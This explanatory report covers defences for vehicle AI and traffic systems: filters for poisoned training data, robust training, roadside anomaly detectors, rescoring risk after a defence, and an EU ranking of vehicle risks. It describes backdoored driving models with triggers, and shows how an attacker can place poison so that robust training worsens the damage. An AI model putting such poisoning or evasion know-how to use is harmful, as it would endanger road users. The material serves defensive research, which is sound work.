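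A filter this good would also make an attack harder to attempt. In Souly and colleagues' experiments on language models, 250 poisoned examples were enough for an attack to work. If an attacker needed that many to survive the filter, they would have to supply about 6,250.

One rival filter stopped significantly more backdoor attacks than SAGE, but it discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50%. Lost accuracy therefore counts against a filter, and it could be a serious problem for a carmaker, because a filter that removes unusual scenes might remove the few pictures of wheelchair users or overturned lorries. SAGE needs confirmed examples of poisoned data, which a carmaker may not have until an attack has been discovered, and Han and colleagues did not test it on road data.

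Robust training reduces the influence of bad examples on the model. One method described by Wang, Wang and Ban drops the small share of examples that fit the model worst. In the earlier invented example, two false "car" records with an acceleration of 0.5 lowered the threshold between cars and trucks from 1.5 to 1.35. Suppose the eight real cars have accelerations of 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5. Dropping the two records that fit worst removes both false ones and restores the threshold to 1.5.

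A subtler attacker adds two records at 1.5 instead. Without any defence, this would lower the threshold to 1.45. The defence makes the attack more damaging because it drops the two records that fit worst, which are now those of the fastest real cars, and so lowers the threshold further, to about 1.38.

Experiments on driving also give mixed results. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes a backdoor in a driving model that nearby vehicles trigger by moving in a particular pattern. Smoothing the recorded movements before training helped somewhat, particularly when the backdoor made the car brake suddenly. DP-SGD, a training method that limits how much any one example can change the model, was ineffective because the poisoned examples did not have unusually large effects on the model. Diluting the poison with synthetic data made matters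 worse in Lazrag and colleagues' experiment, so it is not a safe alternative.

### Defences for live data

Anomaly detectors look for data that break a learned pattern or don't fit a model of how vehicles and traffic move. They can check stored training data, but in traffic systems they often check incoming readings. Wang, Wang and Ban point out that an attacker may poison the data a detector learns from, and that a detector can flag an attack without finding its source.

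Trusted roadside data provide an independent check on other data. In simulations, Wang found that one simple detector with secure roadside data could defend against both stealthy false GPS signals and false data fed to a queue-length model. A city that bought roadside sensors to defend against one of these attacks would also get some protection against the other. But false data from roadside units is one of the 22 attacks and has a high impact rating, so the sensors also need protection.

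Zhang and colleagues tested a roadside detector against two simulated attacks, using 278 pairs of vehicle paths recorded at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In one attack, projected images slow down a car's camera software, so the car does not react to a vehicle already in the roundabout. In the other, the attacker disrupts the car's radio link, which delays data instead of falsifying them. For each pair, the researchers chose the timing that best combined danger with a short, inconspicuous attack. The camera attack caused 251 near-crashes, 49 of which became crashes, compared with none in the original recordings.

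The detector predicts how the vehicles would normally move and flags large departures from the prediction. The U.S. Department of Transportation, in *A Cybersecurity-Enhanced Connected and Automated Vehicle System* (2026), highlights its accuracy of up to 96%. This is the real-time result for the camera attack:

| Real-time test | Attacks missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Average warning before a near-crash |
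|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera attack | 2 of 38 | 1 of 37 | 96% | 1.4 seconds |
| Radio attack | 2 of 28 | 2 of 28 | 93% | 0.4 seconds |

With only 38 attacks in the camera test, the true share of missed attacks could plausibly be as high as 18%. The detector had also trained on attacks of the same kind, so a new kind of attack might be harder to spot.

False alarms are a bigger problem for everyday use. About half the test cases were attacks, whereas almost no real journey involves one. If 10,000 cars a day entered the roundabout and one was under attack, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 37 would produce about 270 false alarms and at most one true alarm each day, and traffic managers would soon ignore the warnings.

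The test did not include poisoned training data. The detector looks for abnormal driving whatever its cause, so it might also detect a car whose model has a backdoor, but only near the sensors and only once the car starts driving abnormally.

### Scoring an attack again after a defence

A defence changes an attack's risk, so the attack needs a new score. In the city's first choice, protecting the signals cuts the expected loss from attacks on them from 40 to 8, while the expected loss from false traffic reports stays at 100.

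Risk ratings can exaggerate how much a defence reduces risk. Under the definitions in NIST's 2002 guide, a filter that stops only one attempt in ten could arguably move an attack's likelihood from high to medium. With the guide's example weights, the score of a high-impact attack would then fall from 100 to 50, although the expected loss had fallen by only 10%.

A better method is to keep the original score and reduce it by the share of loss that the defence prevented in tests, preferably tests with attackers who know about the defence. For a detector, this share also depends on the response to a warning. The roundabout detector caught 36 of 38 camera attacks (95%). If warnings prevented half of the harm from the attacks it caught, the detector would prevent about 47% of the total harm. Zhang and colleagues leave the response to a warning for future work, so nobody yet knows the real figure.

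The analyst should also raise the likelihood of any attack the attacker might switch to. A new filter for poisoned training data protects only models trained after its introduction, so the old score still applies to cars on the road until the carmaker retrains and replaces their models.

### The EU's ranking of vehicle risks

The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) shows how a ranking can guide policy. The group consists of EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Its assessment is available from the European Commission's web page *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security*, published on 13 February 2026.

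Experts from the member states identified 107 risks and rated the impact and likelihood of each by category, with reasons. Fourteen risks received "critical" impact and "medium" likelihood, the highest combination that occurred, and the experts did not rank these fourteen against one another. Outsiders cannot easily check the ratings, because the method is in an internal document and the published assessment gives no individual ratings for the other 93 risks.

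In one of the 14, a hostile country alters an automated driving system during training so that it misbehaves in particular situations abroad or after a particular command. This closely resembles a backdoor, although the group does not say whether the attacker would poison the data or interfere with training in another way. In another, an attacker uses adversarial techniques against the finished system, such as stickers on road signs. The group knew of no recorded attack aimed directly at the AI in vehicles and noted that one would be hard to prove, so the medium likelihood is based on the experts' view that such attacks are plausible.

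The recommendations focus mostly on suppliers, even though supplier risks score the same as the others. The group says existing vehicle-approval rules address ten of the top 14 risks, if carmakers apply them properly. The other four are manipulated training, government pressure on a carmaker to install hidden functions, the same pressure on a major parts supplier, and an attack that overcharges a car's battery.

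A supplier can bypass many of the required controls because it already has access to the vehicle. It can hide a change in an ordinary software update, whose content the manufacturer itself verifies. Fear of lawsuits and lost customers normally discourages abuse, but may not be enough if a government or army forces the supplier to act. The group cites two examples of remote control. In 2022 a manufacturer disabled tractors stolen during the war in Ukraine, and in 2025 researchers at a European bus operator found an undisclosed function that let the manufacturer stop the operator's buses.

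In effect, the group used the scores to make a shortlist, then gave most weight to risks that existing defences do not cover. This is more sensible than treating 14 tied risks as equally urgent, but it makes the priorities depend on how well the approval rules work in practice.

The group recommends that the Commission and member states reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for driving software and for control systems that receive remote updates. Member states should be able to restrict or exclude such suppliers, encourage the use of several vendors, and share information about incidents. Carmakers should take the identified risks into account and strengthen their cloud systems, and charging operators should quickly adopt the security measures that EU law already requires.

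Many of the supply-chain measures come from the NIS Cooperation Group's non-binding *EU ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox* (2026). The European Commission's *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security* (2026) announced a review of progress after one year. The Commission had also proposed in January a framework for trusted supply chains, as part of a revised Cybersecurity Act.

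None of the 16 recommendations specifically mentions checking training data. Excluding a hostile supplier would remove one route to a poisoned model, but a trusted supplier could still train on a public dataset that somebody else had poisoned. Using several vendors would limit how many cars share one faulty model, unless the vendors had all trained on the same data.
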